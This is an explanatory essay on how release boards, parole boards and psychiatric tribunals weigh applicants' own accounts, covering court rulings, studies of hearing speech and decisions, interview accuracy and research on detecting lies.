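# How parole boards, clemency authorities and psychiatric tribunals judge the people who ask them for release

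## Who decides on release, and why do they hear the person?

A release board is any body that decides whether a detained person may go free. Parole boards decide this for prisoners, and psychiatric review boards and tribunals decide it for patients in secure hospitals. Clemency authorities can shorten or cancel a sentence. The applicant, meaning the prisoner or patient whose release is at issue, usually gets some chance to address the board. Courts have argued for decades over how much opportunity to speak applicants must get. Researchers in psychology and criminology have mostly asked how an applicant's words and manner affect the decision, and whether they make it better or worse.

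### The three kinds of board

Parole is conditional release, in which a prisoner lives outside under supervision and can go back to prison for breaking the conditions. The law fixes the release date for mandatory parole, but a board decides whether to grant discretionary parole. *The Psychology of Parole Decision-Making* (Miller, Yelderman and colleagues, 2024) describes discretionary parole as the most widely cited route in the United States.

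The legal test for release varies a good deal. Under English law, as the UK Supreme Court set it out in *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), the board could release a prisoner on an indeterminate sentence (one with a minimum term but no fixed end) only if it was satisfied that protecting the public no longer required confinement. Nebraska's statute in the 1970s, which came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Greenholtz v. Inmates* (1979), required release unless the board found one of four reasons to wait: a substantial risk that the prisoner would break the parole conditions, the chance that release would make the crime seem less serious or weaken respect for law, harm to prison discipline, or the prospect that more treatment or training in prison would help the prisoner live lawfully later. The Nebraska board could therefore lawfully refuse to release someone it considered safe.

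Most American parole board members are political appointees. In *Parole in Perspective*, written for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, Wang (2025) compiled the rules of the 35 states with discretionary parole and found that the governor is involved in appointments in 34 of them. Boards range from three seats in Alabama to 21 in California, though panels of two or three members often hear the cases. Seven boards must include someone with a law enforcement background. Georgia's parole statutes set no qualifications. The English board has members with expertise in psychology or psychiatry.

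A psychiatric review board typically includes both lawyers and psychiatrists, and it considers whether the applicant is mentally ill as well as whether they are dangerous. In the United States, under *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), a state may hold a person acquitted by reason of insanity only while that person is both mentally ill and dangerous. Much of the evidence comes from the clinicians who treat the applicant.

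Clemency covers pardons, commutations (which shorten a sentence) and reprieves (which delay one). The power usually belongs to a president or governor, often advised by a board, and the law seldom sets a test for using it. In Georgia, by contrast, the Board of Pardons and Paroles has had sole authority since 1943 to grant paroles, pardons and reprieves and to commute sentences, including death sentences, according to its 1989 guide, *The parole process*.

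Each of these bodies has a file on the applicant before it hears from them. Nebraska's file held the circumstances of the offence, the report written for the sentencing judge, a social history, the criminal record, notes on conduct and attitude in prison, and the results of physical and mental examinations. In England, the Ministry of Justice prepares the dossier, which also includes the courses the prisoner has taken and expert views on the likelihood of reoffending. Victims, prosecutors and police officers may add statements.

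### From full hearings to decisions on paper

At an English oral hearing, under the rules in force when *Osborn* arose, the panel made its own enquiries into risk. Each side heard the other's evidence and could question witnesses, and the prisoner could speak again at the end. American hearings are often less thorough. *Contemporary United States Parole Board Practices* (Carlson, 1979) surveyed every American paroling authority. The most common answer was 15 hearings a day at 20 to 30 minutes each, and Arkansas reported 110 to 150 a day. Wang found that 28 of the 35 states now allow some face-to-face meeting, but 11 of those 28 hold it by video most or all of the time.

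In 1979 Georgia was the only state that held no parole hearings. By 2025 Wang counted three states whose boards decide without the applicant present: Georgia, Alabama and Texas. *The Parole Process in Georgia*, a 1989 guide by the Georgia Board of Pardons and Paroles, explains that the board relies on investigators to build the file before its members consider it. A parole officer also interviews each new prisoner and fills in a personal history, so some of the applicant's own account reaches the members indirectly. The board's *Fiscal year 2018 annual report* says that meeting prisoners directly has also added information to the file.

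Alabama, unusually, holds public hearings where people can speak for or against release while the applicant stays in prison. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons & Paroles invites victims, officials and police officers who cannot attend to send statements. A bill that would let applicants take part remotely had passed the legislature and was awaiting signature on 7 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *AL SB240* (2026). Victims could choose whether to see or hear the applicant's statement, according to the Alabama Political Reporter's (2026) description of the bill.

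### How much of a hearing does the law require?

Nebraska's parole board had turned down the prisoners in *Greenholtz*. The board interviewed every prisoner informally at least once a year, after reading the file. Those who looked like good candidates went on to a second hearing, where they could bring witnesses and a lawyer but could not hear or question anyone who testified against them. A federal appeals court ruled that every eligible prisoner should have a full formal hearing.

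The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a convicted person has no constitutional right to early release, and that the existence of a parole system creates "no more than a mere hope" of it. Nebraska's law said the board "shall" release a prisoner unless it finds a reason not to. That wording did create an expectation that deserved some protection, but the annual interview and a statement of reasons provided that protection. Burger's argument depended on accuracy. Since the board must decide largely on the file, a formal hearing for everyone would bring "at best, a negligible decrease in the risk of error". None of the nine justices thought the Constitution required such a hearing for everyone.

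The justices disagreed over how far to trust the file. Burger thought the interview gave prisoners enough opportunity to check that the records were theirs. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, collected examples of errors. One Nebraska prisoner's refusal form advised him to join a self-improvement programme when he was already in every programme the prison offered. In a federal case from 1974, a man had failed to win parole because his file wrongly recorded that he had used a gun in a robbery. A psychiatrist had testified to Congress about black men listed as white and Harvard graduates listed with borderline IQs. Nebraska's refusal forms would not have exposed such mistakes, because 370 of the 375 issued over six months had all six recommendations for improvement ticked, whatever the case. An applicant who can read the file, or at least hear what troubles the board, is the person most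 likely to notice an error. That is a solid practical reason for a hearing, although it supports disclosing the file just as strongly.

*Osborn* began with the recall of Michael Osborn to custody in February 2009, on the same day he left prison under supervision. He had taken a detour and reached his hostel 20 minutes late. He disputed much of the official account, including a remark about firearms, and said that the hostel manager had agreed to a later arrival. The Parole Board gave him no oral hearing, which was its normal practice. In 2009–10 it sent 145 of 12,388 comparable recall cases, about 1%, to an oral hearing.

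The UK Supreme Court ruled for Osborn and two other prisoners and said the board must hold an oral hearing whenever fairness requires it. Fairness will often require one when important facts are in dispute, when an explanation must be heard before anyone can judge whether to believe it, or when the assessment of risk depends on characteristics that members can best judge in person. A prisoner does not first have to show a good chance of release, because the hearing may be the only way to show it. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, said that hearings are meant to do more than improve accuracy, because people whose liberty is at stake deserve the respect of a procedure that lets them take part, provided they have something relevant to say. He cited an eighteenth-century judge's remark that God heard Adam before passing sentence, although an omniscient judge could have learned nothing from it.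 He also pointed to research in which prisoners who thought the procedure unfair lost motivation and respect for authority, which can affect how they behave after release.

The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) accepted that members might now have to hold a hearing over a dispute that could make no material difference to the outcome, because the matter was "purely a question of fairness to the prisoner". James Reilly, one of the three prisoners, had finally obtained his hearing in 2011, but the board had refused to release him.

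The two rulings are closer than their results suggest. Nebraska's prisoners all met their board every year, and the American court expressly left open whether the Constitution entitles them to that meeting, whereas the English prisoners had met nobody. The reasoning does differ, though. An American court following *Greenholtz* asks whether more procedure would prevent enough mistakes to justify it, while in England the applicant has a claim to take part even if it would prevent none. Findings about accuracy do not affect the English argument, so most of the research in this field bears only on the American one.

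The strongest argument that hearings make decisions more accurate is that they can show how a person has changed. A file records the crime well but shows little of how the person who committed it has changed over twenty years. Lord Reed thought that a board could not normally judge this fairly without seeing the prisoner. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, by Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, likewise describes the hearing as a comparison between the person at the time of the crime and the person now. The reliance on paper in *Greenholtz* fits awkwardly with the view Burger quoted there with approval, that parole depends on "what a man is and what he may become".

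### Two errors, and why only one is visible

A board can release someone who goes on to commit a serious offence (a mistaken release) or detain someone who would not have (needless detention). Lord Reed mentioned both errors when he warned against assuming that deciding cases on paper, without a hearing, saves money. How often each error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a group who would reoffend.

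Suppose 100 people apply for release and 10 of them would commit a serious offence within three years if released, a base rate of 10%. The board releases 20 of the 100. That is roughly California's rate in 2024, when its board granted parole in about one in five cases (Open Campus, 2025, *Parole boards say education matters their denials tell a different story*). The other figures are invented.

| | Would reoffend seriously | Would not | Total |
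|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Refused | 9 | 71 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

This board makes one mistaken release and 71 needless detentions. If it had drawn lots for the 20 places, it would have made, on average, two mistaken releases and 72 needless detentions. The board's skill therefore halves the failure rate among the people it releases, but nearly all its errors come from releasing so few people.

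In practice nobody can fill in the second row, because only people who are free can reoffend, so a refusal can't be checked directly. This is known as the problem of selective outcomes. Outsiders see only 20 releases and one failure, or 5%. A skilled board would get that result from this group, but a board that drew lots would get it from a safer group with a base rate of 5%. The problem also affects boards' incentives. A mistaken release can damage the governor who appointed the board, and the Vera Institute of Justice's *Parole 101* suggests that boards may lean towards refusal for that reason. Vera campaigns for more parole, but the table supports its point, since mistaken releases are visible and mistaken refusals are not. The failure rate among released people also depends on whether a study counts recidivism as a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to custody.

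Researchers usually report how well something predicts reoffending as a correlation or an AUC. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such pattern. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. If all 100 applicants went free and 10 reoffended, there would be 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the reoffender had the higher score in 630 of them, the AUC would be 630/900, or 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

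A risk score with an AUC of 0.70 can still produce many errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants would reoffend, and that the 30 highest scorers include 6 of them, which is consistent with that AUC. A board that refused all 30 would prevent six serious offences and needlessly hold 24 people. The correlation between being in the top 30 and reoffending would be only about 0.22, so a weak correlation can still provide a useful warning. Neither the AUC nor the correlation proves a cause. If applicants who apologise well are released more often, the reason may be that they have better files.

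This arithmetic is the same wherever the board gets its information, but the applicant is an unusual source. He or she knows more than anyone else in the room about why the crime happened, what has changed since and what he or she plans to do next, but also has the most to gain from a misleading answer. David Stanley's *Prisoners Among Us* (1976), as summarised in Carlson's survey, argued against hearings on the grounds that they were of little use for finding out who would succeed on parole. Stanley observed that in a close case the applicant "has reason to say anything that will help his chances". Board members of the period were confident that they could tell when a prisoner was conning them.

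## Does hearing the person change the decision, and does it make it more accurate?

A hearing can change a decision without improving it. If a board releases an applicant it would have refused on the file alone, whether the hearing made the decision more accurate depends on what he does after release. Researchers can study a hearing's influence by comparing what applicants said with what boards decided, which recordings now make fairly easy. Accuracy is harder to study because researchers have to follow people after release, and the most direct studies date from around 1980.

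### Speech and decisions in Kentucky and Nevada

Büschken and colleagues obtained recordings of 1,659 parole hearings, which the Nevada board held in person in 2017 and the Kentucky board held over Zoom in 2021. The average hearing lasted 12 minutes, in which the applicant spoke about 700 words, and the boards granted parole in 52% of cases. The researchers transcribed the recordings and had a large language model, GPT-4.1, read everything each applicant said and score it from 1 to 10 on several qualities. These included remorse, evasion ("It's hard to explain what happened"), distancing (blaming other people or denying any part in the crime), and self-serving regret (regret over what the applicant has lost by being in prison).

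To check the model's scores, five research assistants read 40 transcripts and classed each as high or low in remorse. Their majority rating matched the model's in 39 of the 40. For evasion, it matched in 34 of 38. Because the assistants sorted transcripts only into high and low, the check doesn't show that small differences in score, such as between a 6 and a 7, are reliable. It also doesn't show that anyone's remorse was real, since the assistants' ratings and the model's scores were based on the same words.

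The researchers then tried to predict the boards' decisions statistically. They began with the applicant's age, sex and race, the type of crime, the state, and the risk assessment the board had. Then they added the length of the hearing, the speech scores and finally some measures of how articulate the applicant was. They judged each step by its pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives every applicant the same chance of parole and rises towards 1 as the predictions improve. It rose from 0.153 (0.159 in their table) to 0.205. Nearly all of the improvement came from the content of the speech rather than the length of the hearing. Speech helps to predict the decision, but most of what separates successful from unsuccessful applicants remains unexplained.

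The table gives the separate associations from the fullest model, which holds everything else in it constant.

| Feature of the applicant's speech | Change in the chance of parole | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, per point | +5 percentage points | Yes |
| Remorse, per point | +4 | Yes |
| Self-serving regret, per point | +3 | Yes |
| Evasion, per point | −2 | Yes |
| Distancing, per point | −2 | Yes |
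| Asking forgiveness, per point | −1.5 | No |
| Talking at length, per extra 100 words | −1 | No |

For an otherwise average applicant, the predicted chance of parole rose from about 40% at the lowest remorse score to more than 80% at the highest. The risk assessment still counted for more. A one-step increase in assessed risk was associated with a drop of 25 percentage points in the predicted chance of parole, about the same as a seven-point drop in the remorse score.

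Büschken and colleagues had treated self-serving regret as a sign that a person had not changed, yet applicants who expressed more of it did better. Perhaps a man who talks about the years he has lost with his children sounds as if he has a reason to stay out of prison. Asking for forgiveness didn't help, and the researchers suggest that boards may hear it as a tactic. The average remorse score was only about 5 out of 10, and they wondered why applicants didn't all express as much remorse as possible, since doing so takes little effort and is hard for a board to check.

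Büschken and colleagues stress that their study is observational, so it can't show that the words caused the decisions. Applicants who speak with remorse may also have behaved better in prison, and the models had no separate measure of prison conduct. Board members who already lean towards release may also ask gentler questions and get more reflective answers. There is some evidence that questioning varies with the outcome. Siskou and Espinoza (2024), cited in the study, found that California's board asked a higher share of yes-or-no questions in hearings that ended in parole.

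Adding speech to the model also shrank the gap between black and white applicants, from about 7 percentage points to 4.5, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that the boards are unbiased, because coherence may partly stand in for education, class or race, as the researchers acknowledge. If a board marks down a way of speaking that is more common among black applicants, controlling for speech will hide the disadvantage.

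### Had the California board already decided?

*Predicting Parole Grants* (Young, Mukamal and Favre-Bulle, 2016), a similar study in California, found no effect of remorse. It analysed 754 hearings held between October 2007 and January 2010, a random tenth of the state's hearings for prisoners serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. Five research assistants read the transcripts, which averaged 150 pages, and recorded whether each applicant had expressed remorse or taken responsibility for the crime. Applicants who had done either were no more likely than others to win parole, once the analysis allowed for more than twenty other factors.

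The conflict with the Kentucky and Nevada findings is smaller than it looks. Young and colleagues merged remorse and responsibility into a single yes-or-no measure, so a grudging "I take responsibility" counted the same as an hour of painful reflection. If most life-sentence prisoners know they must say something like this, the measure can't separate the convincing ones from the rest. The sample also contained few grants of parole. California's board granted parole in about 8% of such hearings in 2008, and at that rate 754 hearings would yield only about 60 grants, which is not many for testing twenty factors at once. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021), a later analysis of more than 700 California hearings, reported that black applicants were less likely than white applicants to get parole, whereas Young and colleagues had found no significant effect of race. A different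 analysis of transcripts like these may therefore find an effect where an earlier one found none.

In California, parole commissioners often asked applicants about the 12 steps of Alcoholics Anonymous and similar programmes, for example by asking them to name step seven. Applicants who couldn't answer had about a fifth of the chance of parole, but those who could answer gained no advantage. This would make sense if commissioners used the hearing mainly to look for reasons to refuse.

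Garber and Maslach had reached a more sceptical conclusion about California in the late 1970s. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, summarised their finding that officials seemed to have made up their minds before the hearing and used it to justify the result. The pair's later, fuller account, *Decision-Making Processes in Parole Hearings* (Maslach and Garber, 1982), analysed tapes of 100 hearings held at San Quentin and Vacaville prisons in 1974. The hearings were fairly short, and the officers mostly led them. Applicants gave minimal answers, which the officers acknowledged without committing themselves. The officers concentrated on the applicant's plans, earlier experience of parole and state of mind in hearings that ended in parole, and asked more about disciplinary trouble and rehabilitation in those that ended in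 refusal.

That difference in topics doesn't prove that the officers had already decided, because even an open-minded officer would ask about fighting if the applicant's file showed a string of recent fights. Nobody recorded what the officers thought before the hearing began, so the tapes alone can't show whether they had already decided.

Researchers who studied other boards came away with a different impression. For *Identity, Discourse, and Rehabilitation in Parole Hearings in the United States* (Lavin-Loucks and Levan, 2018), one researcher spent six months with a Midwestern board and took notes on 438 cases, many of them about people the board had sent back to prison. She also watched the members deliberate after the applicant left, and they often cited what the applicant had just told them as a reason for release or refusal. People don't always give their real reasons, even to colleagues,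 but these deliberations are better evidence of why the board decided as it did than a transcript of the public part of the hearing.

The best way to measure an interview's influence is to record the official's opinion before and after it. Ruback did this in Pennsylvania in 1981, and Carroll and colleagues report that the interviewers' ratings of an applicant's honesty predicted how their recommendations changed. In Carroll and colleagues' own much larger study of the state, interviewers' ratings of an applicant's credibility helped to predict their later judgements of risk, and little in the file predicted those credibility ratings. The interviewers evidently got an impression from the meeting that they had not got from the paperwork.

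In Pennsylvania, the interview seldom led to a different outcome from the one already recommended on paper. A case analyst employed by the board first summarised the file and recommended release or refusal. A single interviewer then spent five or ten minutes on the file, saw the applicant and made a further recommendation, which the board almost always adopted. The five board members who carried out the interviews agreed with the analyst in 90% to 97% of cases. An earlier experiment by Carroll suggests that the analyst's view itself influenced the interviewers. He gave interviewers the same case with and without a comment from the analyst that the person was a good or poor risk, and the comment shifted both their predictions and their recommendations.

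Meeting an applicant changes some officials' minds, but it may change few results in a system where most cases look easy on paper. The results it changes are likely to be in close cases, where an accurate impression would be most useful.

### Forty-seven releases

Ruback and Hopper (1986), in *Decision Making by Parole Interviewers*, extended the before-and-after method by checking the predictions against what happened. In 1982 four interviewers estimated how likely each of 103 applicants was to complete parole successfully, both before and after interviewing them. They also rated how honest each applicant had been. An observer sat in on ten of the interviews to test the reliability of the ratings. The researchers checked the files 32 months later to see who had broken prison rules and who had violated parole seriously enough to have it revoked.

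Information from the interviews significantly affected the interviewers' second estimates. How honest applicants seemed depended on how much information they volunteered, how polite they were, how much they fidgeted and how serious their crime had been. Politeness is a weak guide to what someone will do in two years' time. The seriousness of the crime was already in the file, so if interviewers found people with worse crimes less believable, they were counting the crime twice, once as a fact and once as an impression of character.

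Of the 103 applicants, 47 left prison on parole. Among those 47, the interviewers predicted parole failures less accurately after the interview than before it. Ruback and Hopper concluded that the interviews had not improved the predictions and may have made them worse.

This design is better than most because the same officials judged the same people with and without the interview. But there were only 47 people, and if a quarter of them failed, which was roughly the rate in Pennsylvania, the comparison depends on about 12. The finding also covers only accuracy about failures. Interviewers who came away from every meeting a little more hopeful would miss more of the failures but also be right about more of the successes. They would be more lenient, but not necessarily worse at distinguishing applicants who would fail from those who would succeed.

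A helpful interview can also look harmful when researchers can follow only the applicants who are released. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants would fail on parole. Before the interviews, an official correctly marks 10 of those 20 as likely failures. Afterwards the official correctly marks 12, eight of the original ten plus four new ones, so the interviews have helped. If the board refuses everyone marked as a likely failure after the interviews, the only failures who go free are the eight the official missed. A researcher who can follow only those eight will find that the official marked two of them as likely failures before the interviews and none afterwards, and will conclude that the interviews did harm.

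Real boards don't follow an interviewer's prediction so strictly, and the distortion would be smaller in practice. But it still makes the interview look worse whenever release depends partly on the final judgement. The 1986 result is therefore weak evidence that interviews reduce accuracy. It is also some evidence against the view that they greatly improve it, because these interviewers had every opportunity to show a large improvement.

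### A thousand cases in Pennsylvania

Carroll and colleagues conducted a much larger study. Board members filled in a questionnaire straight after each of 1,035 interviews between October 1977 and May 1978, giving their opinions on matters such as the applicant's risk of future crime and prospects under supervision. The researchers followed 838 of these applicants for a year after their release on parole, and 10.5% received a new conviction in that year. The board counted 25.5% as failures, a wider group that included people who had returned to prison, had absconded or were in custody awaiting a decision on new allegations.

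The researchers correlated seven judgements with four outcomes. Four of the judgements were board members' ratings of the person's prospects, risk of any crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. The other three were the first parole decision, the prison's recommendation and the case analyst's recommendation. The outcomes were failure as the board defined it, a new conviction, a conviction for breaking parole conditions, and absconding. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.06.

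The correlation of 0.06 was the largest of 28, and chance alone could easily produce one of that size. If it were real, it might still matter to a board. If a rating had marked a tenth of the parolees as poor risks, a correlation of 0.06 with failure would mean that about 33% of that tenth failed, against about 25% of the others.

Board members couldn't tell who would reoffend, but they had some idea of whose new crimes would be serious. Among the 88 people with new convictions, those whom members had rated as more likely to commit assault tended to have committed more serious crimes, with a correlation of 0.27. That is useful to a board whose greatest fear is releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. The interview may have contributed little to this, though, because members based their ratings of assault risk largely on past assaults and weapons offences, which were in the file.

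The other predictions seem to have been poor because members relied heavily on behaviour in prison, which had no relation to later convictions. Minor misconduct, such as talking back to a guard or playing a radio too loudly, did predict breaches of parole conditions, since people who resist rules in prison go on resisting them under supervision. Carroll and colleagues caution that members who had decided to refuse parole as a punishment for bad conduct may then have written down a poor forecast to match.

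Missing outcomes are a smaller problem in this study than in most. During the study, Pennsylvania's board paroled all but 42 of the 946 people whom the researchers tracked. Of those whose prospects were rated poor, 34% dropped out of the follow-up, against 10% of the rest, which would weaken any correlation. Still, two-thirds of the poorly rated people remained, and skilled predictions should have shown up among them. However, one year is a short follow-up, the police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and close supervision may have kept some of the riskier people out of trouble. Even a statistical formula that the researchers fitted to the same cases did only modestly better.

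In Carroll and colleagues' study, board members who had both the file and an interview had almost no ability to pick out failures. The study did not test whether the interviews made their judgements worse, though people sometimes cite it as if it had, and the members may have had no such ability before the interview. The prison staff and the case analyst made their recommendations before the board member's interview, and these predicted outcomes no better than the ratings that came after it.

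### How an interview could make a prediction worse

If officials can ignore an interview that tells them nothing useful, holding one shouldn't make their decisions worse. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested that assumption with students at Carnegie Mellon University. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking, in any order, and may ask different people different things.

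In the first experiment, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a particular term. Before predicting, they saw the person's earlier grade average and learned that it was the best single predictor available. Most also predicted a second student's grades from background information alone. Their predictions correlated at 0.31 with actual grades for the students they had interviewed and at 0.61 for those they had not. If they had used the earlier grade average as their prediction for each student they interviewed, the correlation would have been 0.65.

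The researchers attribute this to dilution, people's tendency to rely less on relevant details when they also have irrelevant ones. An interviewer who has read that someone's average is 2.8 should predict something near 2.8. After spending 20 minutes with a lively, organised person, the interviewer gives that number less weight, although liveliness predicts very little.

Dana and colleagues also looked at why interviewers don't notice the damage. Some interviewees were secretly told to answer the second half of the questions more or less at random, following a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviews went smoothly anyway, and student interviewers who had received random answers were just as likely as the others to agree that they had learned something useful. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, meaning that people can build a coherent picture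 of someone from almost any set of answers. They give the example of a job candidate who had the wrong time, arrived 25 minutes late and still got the job. One panel member admired how composed she had been about it, but no one had asked her about the lateness, and she was composed because she didn't know she was late.

Both processes could easily operate in a parole interview. A member who has read about three previous revocations might give them slightly less weight after hearing about a sick mother, a job offer and a new interest in carpentry. The member might also leave with a clear impression of the applicant, though different answers would have produced a different impression that was just as clear.

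But the comparison has limits. The students predicted the grades of only five people, two of them over two different terms. They also had one very good clue, earlier grades, that an interview could distract them from. Pennsylvania's board had nothing nearly as good. In a second experiment, 64 other students watched recorded interviews with new interviewees, and the interviews made no real difference: the correlation was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades were a weaker guide for this group, so there was less accuracy to lose. Parole looks more like the second experiment in that respect, which suggests that a typical parole interview is more likely to be useless than harmful. But none of the students' interviewees had their liberty at stake, and an applicant who wants to mislead the board may do more damage than one who answers at random, because random answers don't all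 mislead in the same direction.

Another serious argument for interviews, even if they don't improve average accuracy, is that an applicant may occasionally reveal something decisive that no file contains, such as a plan to find the former partner who testified against him. Psychologists call this a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's observation that a formula which predicts someone's habits will fail on the day the person breaks a leg. If one such discovery prevents a murder, a board might accept slightly worse predictions in a hundred ordinary cases. Dana and colleagues accept that this could be true in principle, but they doubt that interviewers can spot real broken-leg cues without also seeing many false ones, since sensemaking can lead them to treat an awkward pause as a warning sign. Neither the Pennsylvania study nor the 1986 one included enough serious crimes to settle the question.

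The researchers recommend no longer using unstructured interviews for selection, but the evidence doesn't support going that far for release boards. Interview research is far more extensive in employment, where structured interviews with fixed questions predict somewhat better than unstructured ones. A board could therefore keep the meeting and change how members conduct it. It could also use the hearing to correct errors in the file, which doesn't require judging a stranger.

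### A board that sorted people well without hearings

Researchers can usually see outcomes only for the people whom decision-makers let in or let out, so to test those decisions they need cases where people who were refused got in or out anyway. This happened by accident at a Texas medical school in 1979, when the legislature made it admit 50 more students late in the year. The school had already rejected these students, largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues report that they later did as well as the students the school had originally wanted, in academic work, clinical work and finishing the course.

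Something similar happened in Georgia two years later, with a different result. In March 1981 the governor ordered the state to free several hundred prison beds because local jails were overcrowded. Officials released nonviolent prisoners in order of the release dates the parole board had already set, until they had enough space. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) used 519 of these cases to test how well the board had judged risk.

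The order separated how long the board wanted someone to serve from how long the person actually served, which normally go together. Two prisoners might each have served six months when the order came, though the board had planned to release one after 8 months and the other after 14. If the board could recognise risk, the second prisoner should have been more likely to return to prison. Kuziemko found that, with time served held constant, each additional month the board had recommended was associated with a rise of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of people back in prison within three years, while each additional month actually served was associated with a fall of about 3.3 points.

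The second of those figures may help explain why board members elsewhere have looked so unskilled. If a good board keeps riskier people in longer, and time in prison lowers their risk, then everyone may be about equally risky when they leave. The board's opinions would then hardly correlate with what happened after release, even though the board had judged well. This can explain only part of the Pennsylvania result, because that board released more than 80% of people at their first interview, as soon as they had served the judge's minimum term. But it is a good reason not to treat a correlation near zero as proof that a board cannot judge risk.

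Georgia's success probably counts only slightly in favour of hearing the applicant. Its board was the only one that held no hearings in 1979, and it got prisoners' own accounts mainly from the personal histories that parole officers wrote up. The 1981 release can't show how much weight the board gave to those histories compared with, say, previous convictions. It is also unclear how often members met applicants informally, though they can't have met many in recent years. According to the online publication Inquest, the five members considered 21,790 people in 2020, almost 90 every working day.

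The Georgia result therefore contradicts the most pessimistic reading of the older studies, that boards cannot judge risk at all, but it doesn't show that interviews help them judge it. The study also covered only nonviolent prisoners, and Kuziemko restricted the main analysis to those with sentences of six years or less. The board was deciding how long to hold them, which may be easier than deciding whether someone who has killed should ever be released.

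Discretionary parole may also reduce crime by giving prisoners a reason to behave well, apart from any benefit of accurate decisions. In 1998 Georgia began to require people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90% of their sentences, which left the board almost nothing to decide. Kuziemko found that the prisoners affected broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and returned to prison more often after release than expected from the trend among other prisoners. The most likely reason is that good behaviour could no longer earn them an earlier release. Few prisoners in Georgia could expect to meet the board, but apparently knowing that it would look at their record was enough to influence their behaviour.

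## Can a board tell a true account from a false one?

An applicant's account can improve a decision only if board members believe the true parts and doubt the false ones. Psychologists have been testing how well people can tell the two apart since at least 1941. People who judge by manner and voice do little better than chance, and training, machines and expertise have helped less than their supporters hoped. Checking the account against other evidence takes longer but is more promising.

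### Judging by manner and voice

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 recorded statements lasting just under a minute, with no records or equipment to help them. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and participants were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people lean towards believing what they hear.

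Suppose that 100 applicants address a board and 20 of them lie. The 20 is invented, since nobody knows the real number. If the board's members did as well as the people in these studies, the average result would look like this:

| | Disbelieved | Believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 9.4 | 10.6 | 20 |
| Truthful | 31.2 | 48.8 | 80 |
| Total | 40.6 | 59.4 | 100 |

The members disbelieve about 41 applicants, of whom about 23% are lying. Of those they believe, about 18% are lying. Both figures are close to the 20% of all applicants who lie, so the members' judgement is only weak evidence of who is lying. They judge 58 of the 100 applicants correctly. They would have judged 80 correctly if they had believed everyone, but they would have caught no liars.

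Most of the people judging truthfulness in these studies were college students, but Bond and DePaulo also found 20 direct comparisons between ordinary people and professionals whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists. The professionals were no more accurate. Across the wider set of studies, they were a little more suspicious. In a parole hearing, that would mean catching a few more liars but also disbelieving more honest people.

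Another objection is that students telling small lies in a laboratory have little to lose. Bond and DePaulo found that people motivated to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. An honest applicant who is desperate to go home may therefore make a worse impression than a relaxed one. In experiments that varied speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when speakers were more motivated, but this did not hold across the literature as a whole.

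Researchers know less about lies with serious consequences. Porter and ten Brinke argue in *The truth about lies* (2010) that such lies should be harder to tell and leave more signs, but acknowledge that few studies have looked at real ones. In one that did, police officers watched recordings of people publicly appealing for the return of missing relatives, and did no better than chance at identifying the liars. Porter and ten Brinke also point out that offenders sometimes repeat the same lie for years. Experiments suggest that prepared lies are harder to spot, and most parole applicants have had a long time to prepare.

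Seeing the applicant seems to add little. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, and those who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. Many of the visual signs people look for don't indicate lying. According to a 2003 review cited by Porter and ten Brinke, liars do not fidget or look away more than honest people do. Yet fidgeting made applicants seem less honest to Ruback and Hopper's parole interviewers.

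Lord Reed thought that members could judge some characteristics best in person. That may be true of, say, how clearly someone understands a release plan, but this research gives no reason to think it is true of honesty. Questioning someone face to face may even make a member more trusting. In the few experiments on this, people judged a speaker more truthful when they were talking to them than when they were only watching.

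### Can parole officers learn to do better?

In a small study, Canadian federal parole officers became much better at telling true accounts from false ones. Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000), in *Truth, Lies, and Videotape*, gave the officers two days of training, five weeks apart. On each day the officers judged 12 recordings of people describing real or made-up personal experiences, six before that day's training and six after. The trainers corrected common myths about liars, explained which signs were more and less reliable, and gave the officers practice with feedback.

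Thirty-two officers took part on the first day and 20 on the second. Their accuracy rose from 40.4%, worse than guessing, to 76.7% in the final set. Each set contained only six recordings, so the average officer went from about 2.4 correct answers to 4.6.

The researchers also had three groups of students judge the same 24 recordings. One group received neither feedback nor advice. Like everyone else, it began no better than chance, but by the end it averaged 3.75 correct answers out of six (62.5%). The trained officers averaged less than one more correct answer than these untrained students.

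Training cannot explain the untrained students' improvement. They may have benefited from practice, or the last six recordings may have been easier, and either would have raised the officers' scores too. The final gap of 14 percentage points is one rough measure of what the training added. Comparing how much each group improved gives a larger figure, perhaps as much as 24 points, because the officers started lower. But the study had no group of untrained parole officers, and the 12 officers who missed the second day may have differed from the 20 who came back.

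Bond and DePaulo left training studies out of their totals, but their comment on untrained judges who score around 70% is relevant here. They observe that such scores come from tests with only a few statements and are most likely due to chance. Porter and ten Brinke report that a later, two-hour version of the training produced a gain of only about 12%.

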